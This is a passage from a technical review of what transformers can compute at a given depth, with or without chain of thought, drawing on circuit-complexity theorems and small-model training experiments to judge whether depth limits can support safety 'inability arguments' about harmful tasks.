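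*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain of thought. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, but a linear number is enough to recognise every regular language. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time.

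To solve any problem in P, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer's output records every move the machine makes and every symbol it writes. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get the head's current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

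Running a model many times in parallel does not replace one long chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves it. Assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss on large graphs, because the whole vote still fits into a TC0 circuit. An evaluator therefore can't take a model beyond TC0 by sampling it thousands of times if each sample is short.

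An answer of a few tokens adds only a few forward passes, but if the answer grows with the input, the model can use it as a chain of thought. The TC0 theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that has to write a long program "without reasoning".

### Failing on some inputs and still scoring well

All the limits so far concern the worst case. A proof that a transformer cannot solve the A5 word problem shows only that the transformer gets at least one sequence wrong, so it might get every other sequence right.

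*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nearly all the sequences in a test contain at most three moves that change anything, and the other moves leave the cups where they are. A shallow circuit can find these moves by counting along the sequence, then multiply them with a small table. Its accuracy can be at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which for 100 moves is closer to perfect than any test could measure. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no shallow circuit can solve the whole task, because rare sequences contain many moves that change the cups' positions.

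Rough shortcuts can also help a lot. Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on a tree of majority votes, in which groups of three bits vote, then groups of three results vote, until one result remains. This task is in NC1, and nobody knows whether it is in TC0. The transformer got 79.7% right with 27 bits at the bottom and 68.4% with 729. A small network given only the share of 1s did equally well, so the transformer had probably learned to count the 1s and ignore the tree. When the training also rewarded correct results for the smaller branches, accuracy became nearly perfect for trees with three or four rounds, which shows that the original failure on those trees came from the training rather than the depth.

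A harmful task may well have shortcuts like these. Someone who wants to break into a computer doesn't need a method that works on every possible system, so a safety case needs a bound on how often a model succeeds.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues try to provide such a bound. For inputs of length *n* drawn from a given distribution, they define a task's ceiling at depth *d* and size *s* as the highest probability of a correct answer among all circuits with at most *d* levels and *n*ˢ gates. One has to fix *d* and *s* before comparing circuits, because otherwise a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of length *n*, and the ceiling would always be 1.

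They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial* if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right.
- It is *average-case serial* if, for large *n*, every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of the inputs.
- It is *maximally serial* if, for large *n*, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

The word problems of different groups show how these differ. S5 is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects.

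| Word problem | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for large *n* | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A5, nearly always with three or fewer real moves | Depends on the moves | Almost 1 | Inherently serial |
| S5, random moves | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, random moves | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

The last three rows assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. In S5, a shallow circuit can determine whether the product is odd or even by counting the odd permutations. This rules out half the possible answers and doubles the accuracy of a guess. A5 has no such partial information.

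The proof for A5 turns any sequence into a random one. Given the moves *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, it draws random elements *h*₀, …, *h*ₙ of the group and replaces each *g*ᵢ with *h*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹*g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. The new moves are completely random, but in their product the neighbouring *h*s cancel, which leaves the original product with *h*₀⁻¹ before it and *h*ₙ after it. Since *h*₀ and *h*ₙ are known, the product of the random sequence is enough to recover the original product.

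If A5 is hard for shallow circuits on some inputs, it is hard on nearly all of them. Suppose some shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random sequences. One could disguise a single hard sequence in polynomially many random ways, run the circuit on all of them in parallel, and compare its answers with its known pattern of errors. In A5 only one product fits that pattern, so the combined circuit would solve every sequence. It would also still be shallow, which contradicts the assumption that some inputs are hard for shallow circuits.

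### What the ceiling implies for a chain of thought

The *Necessity* theorem of He and colleagues states that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy falls to the ceiling of the task or below. The model may have run thousands of passes to write its chain, but after the replacement its answer depends only on a shallow step that produces the new text and one forward pass that reads it. Together these form a shallow circuit, and by definition no shallow circuit beats the ceiling. On a maximally serial task, this means the model does no better than guessing.

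This holds for any weights and any training method, which makes it attractive for an inability argument about a model working without its chain of thought.

Two further theorems concern the chain itself. The *Depth* theorem implies that a model above the ceiling must rely on chains that no shallow circuit could have written. If a shallow circuit can imitate the model's chains so well that the two differ with probability at most 5%, the model's accuracy is at most five percentage points above the ceiling. According to the *Locality* theorem, a shallow circuit that reads the question and the finished chain can find the answer at least as often as the model does. He and colleagues extend the first two results to models that pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next. Such a model stays under the ceiling if the number of these hidden steps is fixed, but may exceed it if the number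 grows with the input.

All of this depends on knowing the ceiling. He and colleagues know it for word problems but list it as unknown for the mathematics benchmarks they also test. Nobody has worked it out for a hacking task either.

Even for A5, the ceiling of 1/60 holds only for "sufficiently large *n*", and how large that is may depend on *d* and *s*. The proof also assumes a slightly stronger conjecture than usual: that shallow circuits fail at every large length. Under the ordinary conjecture, the bound holds at infinitely many lengths but could fail at others. Small transformers trained by He and colleagues multiply short A5 sequences without a chain, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. The theorem doesn't predict the length at which this happens, which is known only from experiment.

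### Why a deployed model gets no number

A deployed model might accept up to 256,000 tokens and store a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits, at each position. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the table for the feedforward network at one position can then need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. A table of that size could also list the product of every A5 sequence up to about 11,000 moves long, so a limit on circuits of this size does not rule out any computation on shorter sequences.

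A circuit that did the model's arithmetic directly would be far smaller. But an evaluator would then need to know the input length at which circuits of that size can no longer solve the A5 word problem, and the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ does not give that length.

Treating the precision as constant puts the model in AC0, where proven bounds exist. Håstad proved, in a result cited by He and colleagues, that on random inputs a circuit with *d* levels and *S* gates computes the parity of *n* bits with probability at most ½ + 2^(−κ*n*/(log *S*)^(*d*−1)), where κ is an unspecified constant. Suppose κ is 1, the logarithm is to base 2, and the circuit has *n*² gates. For 256,000 bits and 4 levels, the bound is about 52%, barely better than guessing. At 5 levels it exceeds 100% and so excludes nothing. At 60 levels, it would fall below 100% only for inputs of around 10¹⁸² bits or more.

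A 60-level circuit can easily compute the parity of any 256,000-bit input, even though AC0 as a class "cannot compute parity", so a tighter bound would not rule this out. A tree that combines the bits in pairs needs 18 rounds, or 54 levels if each exclusive-or takes three levels of AND, OR and NOT gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results don't rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when *n* is relatively small, and they leave extending the results to small *n* for future work. TC0 is also too coarse to distinguish models by depth, which is the comparison an evaluator most wants to make. It allows any constant depth, so the same bound applies to a model with 6 layers and one with 600.

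## Proofs about how power grows with depth

The TC0 bound is the same for every fixed depth. Since 2024, theorists have proved finer results that relate the number of layers to the size of the task. Several include explicit formulas, so we can calculate what they imply for 80 layers, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and a prompt of a million tokens.

### Following a chain of pointers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called *k*-hop induction heads. Each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the final letter is *a*. The most recent earlier *a* is the sixth letter, so the first hop leads to the *b* that follows it. The most recent *b* before that one is the fourth letter, so the second hop leads to the *c* that follows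 it, which is the answer for *k* = 2.

Although each hop starts where the previous one ended, a transformer can follow *k* hops with only ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers by working from every position at once. After two layers, each position has a pointer to the position one hop away. In the third layer, each position looks up the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which leads two hops away. The fourth layer reaches four hops, and every further layer doubles the distance.

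With 80 layers, the formula covers every *k* below 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³. No real prompt contains a chain that long. A chain in a million-token prompt can make at most a million different hops, and 21 layers are enough for that. The construction needs only one attention head and short vectors, but it assumes that the feedforward part of a layer can compute any function of a position's vector. A real network might therefore need somewhat more layers. Even so, an evaluator can't estimate the depth a task requires by counting the steps a person would take.

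To show that fewer layers would not be enough, Sanford and colleagues use a model of distributed computing called massively parallel computation. Many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, every machine can compute any function of its own data, then send and receive a limited number of words. A transformer with *R* + 1 layers can simulate any *R*-round protocol, as long as the machines' memory is small. Conversely, a protocol can simulate an *L*-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. It assigns one machine to each token and another to each pair of tokens, because attention compares every pair.

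Because of this match, many results about parallel computing also apply to transformers. For example, if any two connected points of a graph are at most *D* steps apart, a known protocol finds the graph's connected parts in about log *D* rounds. A transformer can therefore find them with a number of layers proportional to log *D*.

The lower bound relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is that no such protocol can distinguish one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2 points in fewer rounds than some constant times log *N*. Nobody has found a faster protocol or proved that none exists. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers needed for *k* hops must grow in proportion to log *k*.

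This bound does not constrain real models. It applies only when *k* is at most about the square root of the prompt length, so for a million-token prompt *k* can be at most about 1,000. It also requires the vector length times the number of attention heads to be less than *k*, and a model with vectors of length 4,096 exceeds that limit even with a single head. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no minimum number of layers for any particular *k*.

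Sanford and colleagues also compare depth with chain of thought, without relying on a conjecture. To follow *k* hops in a prompt of *N* tokens, a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* tokens of chain of thought, unless its width (including the number of heads and the bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. With a million tokens and ten hops, *N*/*k*⁶ is 1, so the result is informative only when there are very few hops or the prompt is very long.

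### Regular languages and graph connectivity

Theorems about fixed depth don't establish how large an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle on a problem outside TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) answers this for two problems that are outside TC0 under the usual conjectures.

The first is recognising regular languages, which include the A5 word problem. The transformer combines neighbouring pieces of the input in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, as in the tree for A5. Each round of combining takes four layers and the rest of the work takes five, so an input of *n* tokens needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers.

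Merrill and Sabharwal give limits of 107 tokens for a 32-layer model and 440,000 for an 80-layer one. These figures ignore the rounding in the formula, which matters because a model can't do part of a round. With rounding, 32 layers allow six rounds, or 64 tokens, and 80 layers allow 18 rounds, or 262,144 tokens. A million tokens would take 85 layers.

The numbers also depend on whether the layers can differ. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. A single set of weights then works for every input length, but each round takes eight layers, so 80 layers can handle inputs of only up to 256 tokens.

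The second problem is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a graph has a path from one given point to another. The transformer keeps a table of which pairs of points have a path of length 1 or less between them, then 2 or less, then 4 or less, and so on. To double the length, it checks for each pair (*i*, *j*) whether the table already has a path from *i* to some third point *m* and one from *m* to *j*. Each doubling takes two layers, and the total for *n* points is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers.

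By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But prompt length is a much tighter limit than depth in this construction, because the input has to list all *n*² pairs of points, plus *n*³ filler tokens to test every possible third point. A prompt of a million tokens has room for only 99 points, which a 32-layer model can handle. A graph of 2.1 billion points would need about 10²⁸ tokens.

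These results all prove that suitable weights exist. They don't imply that a 32-layer model must fail on a string of 65 tokens. They assume an idealised transformer whose attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens, whose precision grows with log *n*, and whose layers can each read selected parts of the incoming vector. The connectivity construction also needs some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models lack. The regular-language theorem allows a different transformer for each language, so a complicated language may require a very wide one.

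Merrill and Sabharwal also ask whether adding width or written tokens could replace extra layers. Like filler tokens, width that grows polynomially with *n* leaves a transformer of fixed depth in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, such a transformer would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve the hardest regular languages at every length. A chain of thought whose length grows only like log *n* also leaves the model in TC0, so adding log *n* layers achieves more than writing log *n* tokens.

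*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes the same difference using a computation graph, which has a node for every input and every operation. A looped transformer can work through the graph level by level, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the graph's depth. A chain of thought goes node by node, as in the earlier simulation of circuits, so its length is proportional to the number of nodes. A tree that combines 1,024 inputs in pairs has a depth of 10 but 2,047 nodes. The proof that a chain of thought cannot match a looped transformer in the same number of steps again depends on unproven assumptions about circuit classes, and it compares only the number of steps. For some tasks that involve random sampling, Xu and Sato find that a chain of thought has the advantage.

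### Composing functions under causal masking

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on a conjecture. It applies to decoders, the usual design for language models. Unlike encoders, decoders use causal masking, which prevents each position from seeing later ones.

The task is to apply *L* functions one after another. The prompt contains a lookup table for each function, a starting value, and a list of extra inputs *w*. The model looks up the starting value in table 1. It then looks up the result, together with the first entry of *w*, in table 2, and so on up to table *L*. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, from table *L* to table 1, followed by the starting value and *w*.

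A decoder with *L* + 1 layers can do this with very little width. Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with *L* layers cannot do it if its width is at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*), where *n* is the prompt length. Width here means the product of the number of attention heads, the length of each head's vectors and the number of bits used to store each number.

Without causal masking, the doubling trick from the *k*-hop task would work here too. Each entry in a table could look up where it leads in the next table, and about log *L* layers would be enough. But where an entry leads depends on *w*, which comes after all the tables, so a decoder's table positions can't attend to it. They would have to compute an answer in advance for every possible *w*, and a narrow vector can't store that many answers.

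The proof treats the layers as rounds of communication between players who each hold one part of the prompt. In each round, a player can question those who hold earlier parts. The length of the replies is at most proportional to the width times the length of the questioner's own part. The earlier tables are much larger than the later ones, so no player can receive a whole earlier table. The players with the earlier parts retain nothing from the questions, because information in a decoder never flows back to earlier positions. The proof shows that after each round, a large set of possible tables would still have produced the same replies. After *L* rounds, the final player can't distinguish between the tables that remain, even though they lead to different answers.

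A comparable bound for encoders would be far harder to prove. Chen and colleagues show that it would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits, which would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Small encoders can simulate such circuits, so any function too hard for the encoders is also too hard for the circuits.

The bound also depends on the layout of the prompt, because of the difference between encoders and decoders. If the prompt repeated the tables after *w*, the positions in the second copy could attend to *w*, so a decoder should also be able to use the doubling trick.

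At a million tokens, the formula gives these widths:

| Layers | Exponent 2^(−4*L*) | Width at or below which the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1.003 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.00000000001 |
| 60 | about 6 × 10⁻⁷³ | 1, to 70 decimal places |

The narrowest possible transformer, with one head, vectors of length one and one-bit numbers, has a width of 1, and the next possible width is 2. At three layers, the theorem therefore rules out only the narrowest transformer. The other two rows are purely formal, because the theorem applies only when *L* is at most roughly log log *n*, which is between 4 and 5 for a million tokens.

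A typical model with 32 heads, vectors of length 128 in each head and 16-bit numbers has a width of 65,536. Ruling out such a model with even three layers would require a prompt of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ tokens, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to find a function that is easy for shallow quantum circuits but hard for narrow transformers of constant depth. Its own bound is polynomially weaker. The paper notes that almost all known lower bounds on transformer width come from communication arguments of this kind.

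### A new ability with every layer

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves the sharpest kind of threshold, in which each additional layer makes a new task possible. C-RASP is a small programming language whose basic operation is to count how many positions so far meet some condition. For example, a program can check that brackets match by first testing that there are as many opening as closing brackets. It then counts the positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones so far, and tests that this count is zero. The second test nests one count inside another, so the program has depth 2.

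For a particular kind of transformer, Yang and colleagues show that *k* layers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs of depth *k* can define. One example uses strings made of alternating blocks of *a*s and *b*s, such as *aabbba*, which has three blocks. A transformer of this kind with *k* layers can recognise the strings with exactly *k* blocks, but none can recognise those with exactly *k* + 1, whatever its width and weights. The limit for 80 layers is therefore 80 blocks. If the model instead has to predict which symbols may come next at each point in a valid string, the limit rises by two, to 82 blocks for 80 layers.

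The proof removes one level of counting at a time. The innermost conditions of a program compare counts, for example "twice the number of *a*s is at most three times the number of *b*s". If the two counts are the coordinates of a point, a string traces a path across a plane, and each condition is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. A long enough string passes through a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. The proof fixes the parts of the string before and after the rectangle. Inside the rectangle, each innermost condition stays true or stays false, so constants can replace these conditions and the program loses a level.

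Repeating this eventually leaves a program of depth 1. Such a program can compare only total counts in the part of the string that is still free, so its answer stays the same if a block of *b*s and a block of *a*s swap places. This swap can turn a string of 81 blocks into one of 83, so the program can't always distinguish the two.

This theorem needs no conjecture and covers models with a single set of weights for all input lengths, as deployed models have. The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Sanford and colleagues let the weights change with the length. But it has other restrictions:

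- The transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. Real hardware rounds those too.
- In the basic version, the transformer has no position encodings. A model that can pick out the previous token only has to count the changes of letter, which takes one level of counting however many blocks there are. Yang and colleagues prove the same hierarchy for three common kinds of position encoding, but with a different family of languages.
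- The theorem gives no length at which the failure begins. For models with position encodings, Yang and colleagues expect failures only on extremely long inputs. Without them, the shallow models they trained already failed on many strings of a few hundred symbols.

Greater width probably raises the string length at which failures must begin. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the width needed to run a C-RASP program as about twice its number of variables, so a model of width 4,096 could run a program with around 2,000 variables. Each comparison in a program adds another line to the plane, so the proof generally needs a longer string to find an empty rectangle when the program is larger.

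### Compressed caches and a barrier

One other result gives a finite limit at realistic sizes, but only for models that discard part of their input. Language models cache the keys and values of earlier tokens, and some systems delete entries to save memory. Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, studies how these deletions affect the depth needed to follow a chain of *k* pointers among *n* tokens.

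If each layer can read only *s* cached tokens, the answer of a model with *L* layers can depend on at most 1 + *Ls* tokens. The end of a chain of *k* pointers depends on *k* tokens, so the model needs at least (*k* − 1)/*s* layers to find it. For example, a model with 80 layers that reads 1,000 cached tokens per layer cannot correctly follow every chain of more than 80,001 pointers in a million tokens. This counting argument resembles the earlier one about circuits with two-input gates.

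Wang proves this bound for systems that choose which tokens to keep based only on tokens they have already processed. If the attention heads keep different tokens, *s* is the total across heads. The limit comes from how much of the prompt the model can access, so a developer can remove it by enlarging the cache. If the model keeps every token, the bound falls to one layer.

A second proven bound comes from how much information one layer can pass on. The model needs at least log₂ *n* divided by the width in layers, where width again means heads times vector length times bits. Wang conjectures that, when the cache is small, the number of layers must be at least some constant times the product of the two bounds, each rounded up. The proof lacks one step, about how closely the choice of cached tokens can follow the chain. Wang's formula for the smallest workable cache in narrow models also depends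 on this conjecture.

The conjecture would make little difference for a model of standard size. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, while the width of the typical model above is 65,536, so the second factor rounds up to 1 and the product is no larger than the first bound.

Wang also proves a barrier theorem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. It applies to proofs that divide the chain into stretches and count how many outcomes the model has to distinguish in each. Once the width is at least log₂ *n*, no proof of this type can show that more than about *k*/*s* layers are necessary, because each stretch ends at one of *n* tokens and a single layer can pass on enough bits to identify it. Wang admits that this looks almost tautological, but the theorem covers finite-precision versions of Sanford and colleagues' method. Wang suggests that communication arguments for pointer chasing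 might get past the barrier, if someone can adapt them to transformers without relying on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

### Which theorems bind at real sizes

The table below compares the possibility results with the limits for 80 layers and a million tokens. Its middle column assumes ideal weights and each theorem's own version of the transformer.

| Task | Within reach of 80 layers | Proven limit for a model of normal width |
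|---|---|---|
| *k*-hop | Every chain that fits in the prompt | None |
| Regular languages | Inputs of up to 262,144 tokens | None |
| Graph connectivity | Every graph that fits, up to 99 points | None |
| Composing functions | 79 functions | None |
| Alternating blocks, no position encodings | 80 blocks | 81 blocks, at some unknown length |
| Pointer chasing, 1,000 cached tokens per layer | No explicit number | 80,001 pointers |

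An inability argument depends on the results in the right-hand column, where the only finite limit concerns what a model can read. The results in the middle column make such an argument harder, because they show that a few dozen layers can perform tasks that seem to need thousands of sequential steps. A developer who claims that a harmful task is too long for an 80-layer model would have to show that no shortcut like doubling exists for it.

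The best candidates for such tasks are the hardest problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve these unless every problem in P has a very fast parallel algorithm, which most theorists doubt. The same holds if the depth grows like any fixed power of log *n*. This result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the size of the smallest circuit that an 80-layer model would get wrong.

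## Small transformers trained at different depths

Almost all of these theorems concern ideal weights. To see what weights training produces in practice, several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on tasks from the theorems, varying the number of layers. If a model learns the task, its depth is sufficient, but if it fails, either the depth or the training could be at fault. These experiments are therefore better for refuting claims that a given depth is insufficient for a task than for supporting them.

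### Hops and blocks

Sanford and colleagues trained models to follow chains of *k* pointers, the *k*-hop task for which their doubling method needs only ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers. The models had two to six layers, four attention heads, vectors of length 128, and between 0.4 and 1.2 million parameters. Each 100-token input consisted of a value of *k* from 0 to 16, followed by a random string over a four-letter alphabet. Training lasted 100,000 steps, with 32 new inputs at each step.

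For each depth, the table shows the error at the longest chain the doubling method covers and at a chain one hop longer. Guessing among the four letters would give an error of about 75%.

| Layers | Longest chain covered | Error at that length | Error one hop further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 7 | 11% | 22% |
| 5 | 15 | 38% | 41% |

Sanford and colleagues describe a sharp transition at the depth given by the formula. The error does jump there with two layers, but with five layers the errors alone don't show a clear boundary. The results better fit a looser prediction, that each extra layer doubles the length of the chain a model can follow. Models with two, three, four, five and six layers follow 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, with errors of about 6% or less. These chains are roughly half the length that ideal weights would allow. Every model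 trained for the same number of steps, so unfinished training could explain some of the shortfall.

In some cases the models also did better than the formula predicts. A four-layer model got 78% of answers right at eight hops, although doubling takes it only to seven. Sanford and colleagues suggest two reasons. The vectors have more entries than the string has tokens, so a model may be able to store much of the input at one position and leave the rest to the feedforward part. Also, with only four letters, the most recent match is usually only a few positions back.

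Doubling both the vector length and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine the threshold, even on a toy task. Widening used parameters less efficiently, since the wide five-layer model has 4.0 million and the narrow six-layer one has 1.2 million.

Some of the trained models seem to use doubling. On one 16-hop input, the attention heads that Sanford and colleagues plotted for layers three to six of a six-layer model attended one, two, three and eight hops back, compared with one, two, four and eight in the proof's method.

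Yang and colleagues tested a more precise prediction. They proved that each extra layer lets a transformer without position encodings handle strings with one more block of repeated letters, and that no choice of weights can overcome the limit at a given depth. They then trained models of different depths, tested them on strings longer than those in training, and found that the theorem "closely predicts" the depth a model needs. This is the best case for a depth threshold because the proof establishes both what a model of a given depth can do and what it can't. But neither the theorem nor the experimental result carries over to models that can pick out the previous token.

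### Two measurements of the same limit

The A5 word problem, the shell game with five cups, offers the most useful comparison because two groups measured how far models of different depths can follow it in one pass. In both experiments, the model had to give the running product after every move, so it received a training signal at each position, not only at the end.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 layers and vectors of length 512 on 100 million sequences. They recorded the last position where a model was still at least 95% accurate, and kept the best result at each depth. The results fit the line *d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 (*r*² = 0.93), where *d* is the number of layers and *n* is the number of moves, so doubling the number of moves takes 4.8 more layers.

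Their proof needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, or four per doubling of *n*, and they treat the similar slopes as strong support for the theory. But the constant terms differ by about 21 layers. By the proof's formula, a 24-layer model can handle 16 moves, while the fitted line gives about 313. A developer who mistook the formula for an upper limit would dangerously underestimate the model's capability, by a factor of almost 20.

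He and colleagues used models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, also with vectors of length 512, on sequences of 8 to 128 moves. They measured how far a model could go while staying at least 90% accurate at every position.

| Layers | Moves covered by the proof | Merrill and Sabharwal, fitted line | He and colleagues, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Outside the fitted range | About 8 |
| 4 | None | Outside the fitted range | About 30 |
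| 8 | 1 | 31 | About 110 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 | Not tested |
| 24 | 16 | 313 | Not tested |

At a given depth, the number of moves in the last column stayed about the same however long the input was, which is good evidence that depth was limiting the number of steps. Accuracy on the final answer collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer model still got 88.6% right at 64.

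But the two groups found different limits. With eight layers, He and colleagues' models tracked more than three times as many moves as the fitted line gives, after training on about 2.6 million sequences per model instead of 100 million. The different pass marks are unlikely to explain this gap. The slopes differ too. He and colleagues' models needed about one extra layer to double the number of moves tracked between two and four layers, and about two between four and eight, compared with 4.8 in the fitted line. A two-layer model that tracks eight moves also can't be combining them in pairs with one round per layer, because two rounds would cover only four moves.

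The fitted line has some weaknesses. Merrill and Sabharwal ran between three and eight models per depth and took the best result, which favours depths with more runs. The first 24-layer models all reached 128, the maximum length in their training, so the team trained more models on longer sequences. The line describes what one training method achieved, so it can't establish that fewer layers would never be enough, and measurements by He and colleagues suggest that they often are.

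Merrill and Sabharwal also varied the width while keeping six layers. Each doubling of the width let the model track only about seven more moves. According to the two fitted lines, a 12-layer model of width 512 can track 55 moves, and a six-layer model would need a width of around 11,000 to match it. This agrees with the theory that adding depth is a much more efficient way to get more serial steps than adding width. Width still matters over smaller ranges, since going from 512 to 1,024 at six layers helped nearly as much as adding two layers.

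### Shortcuts through automata

The shell game is an example of an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another with each input symbol. The obvious way to find the final state is to apply the symbols one at a time, which takes one step per symbol. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers can get the same answer with far fewer layers than there are symbols. They call such solutions shortcuts.

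Every automaton has a shortcut that combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, as in the tree for A5, and uses a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. To find the parity of a string, one attention head can average over all earlier positions to get the share of 1s, and the feedforward part can work out whether their number is odd. A memory cell that the input sometimes overwrites is also easy, because attention only has to find the most recent write. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every solvable automaton breaks down into counters and memory cells of this kind, connected in sequence. The number of layers a solvable automaton needs therefore depends on its number of states, but not on the input length.

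Tracking position in a corridor with a wall at each end allows a particularly short shortcut. The inputs are "left" and "right", and a move into a wall has no effect. To find the current position, a model needs only the most recent contact with a wall and the number of moves in each direction since then. Two layers are enough, whatever the length of the corridor or the sequence. When Liu and colleagues looked inside a trained model, they found attention heads that picked out the most recent visits to each wall.

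"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained models with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including A5, which isn't solvable. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they could not have memorised the answers. More complicated automata needed more layers, as the theory suggests. The general theorem for solvable automata allows widths that grow doubly exponentially with the number of states, while models of ordinary width learned accurate solutions, so worst-case constructions can greatly overstate the resources a task needs in practice.

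These solutions were fragile. Liu and colleagues trained models to compute parity on strings with, on average, equal numbers of 0s and 1s. When they tested the models on strings with other proportions, accuracy fell, and the errors were concentrated on strings whose number of 1s was rare in training. A model that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd would be expected to fail this way. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

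An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, remained perfectly accurate on the same tests. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens did too. The LSTM also performed better when most of the intermediate states were missing from the training data.

This fragility does little to support an inability argument. A model may fail on longer inputs because its lookup table stops at the counts it has seen, even though its depth would allow a longer table. Further training could then fix the failure with no added layers. An evaluator who tests a model only on unfamiliar inputs might mistake a gap in its training for a limit of its architecture.

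### Solutions that training misses

He and colleagues included tasks that shallow circuits can provably solve, which makes it possible to distinguish a limit of depth from a failure of training. One is the word problem of the group A4 × Z5, which is to find the product of a sequence of the group's elements. Each element combines one of the 12 even permutations of four objects with a number from 0 to 4. The order of the elements matters, but the group is solvable, so a shallow circuit can find the product of any sequence.

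Their four-layer models did not find such a circuit. On sequences of 64 and 128 moves, the models learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the moves, which leaves four candidates, and then guessed among those. Six repeated runs all scored between 24.9% and 25.1%. These results alone do not show that the task needs more serial steps than four layers can provide. The collapse on A5 is similarly weak evidence that TC0 and NC1 differ, because a collapse can also occur on a problem inside TC0.

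In some cases, the training signal mattered more than depth. When He and colleagues gave the models only the final answer instead of every running product, the models learned nothing on any of the groups. They couldn't add eight numbers modulo 60, which models trained on every running product could do. Random initial weights also mattered, since 15 of 18 runs trained on every running product learned parity almost perfectly and the other three stayed at chance.

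He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write down only some of the running products. Even when a model wrote every second product, and so had to handle only two new moves at each step, its accuracy stayed at chance. They take this to mean that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain of every second product does grow with the input, and four-layer models can track about 30 moves in one pass when they get a training signal at every position. It is more likely that this way of training didn't teach the models to combine two moves.

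Easy examples can help training get started. Merrill and Sabharwal could not train their models directly on long A5 sequences, so they started with sequences of two moves and repeatedly doubled the length. They suspect that while a model still gets the early moves wrong, its errors on later ones mostly add noise.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the training examples alone determine whether a one-layer transformer learns to solve a task by writing out its reasoning. The model receives the edges of two chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain containing that point. It gets a reward only for a correct final answer. If enough of the examples start near the end, the model learns to follow the chain one point at a time, and this also works for longer chains than it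 has seen. Without those examples, even exponentially long training leaves a model of the same depth almost unchanged.

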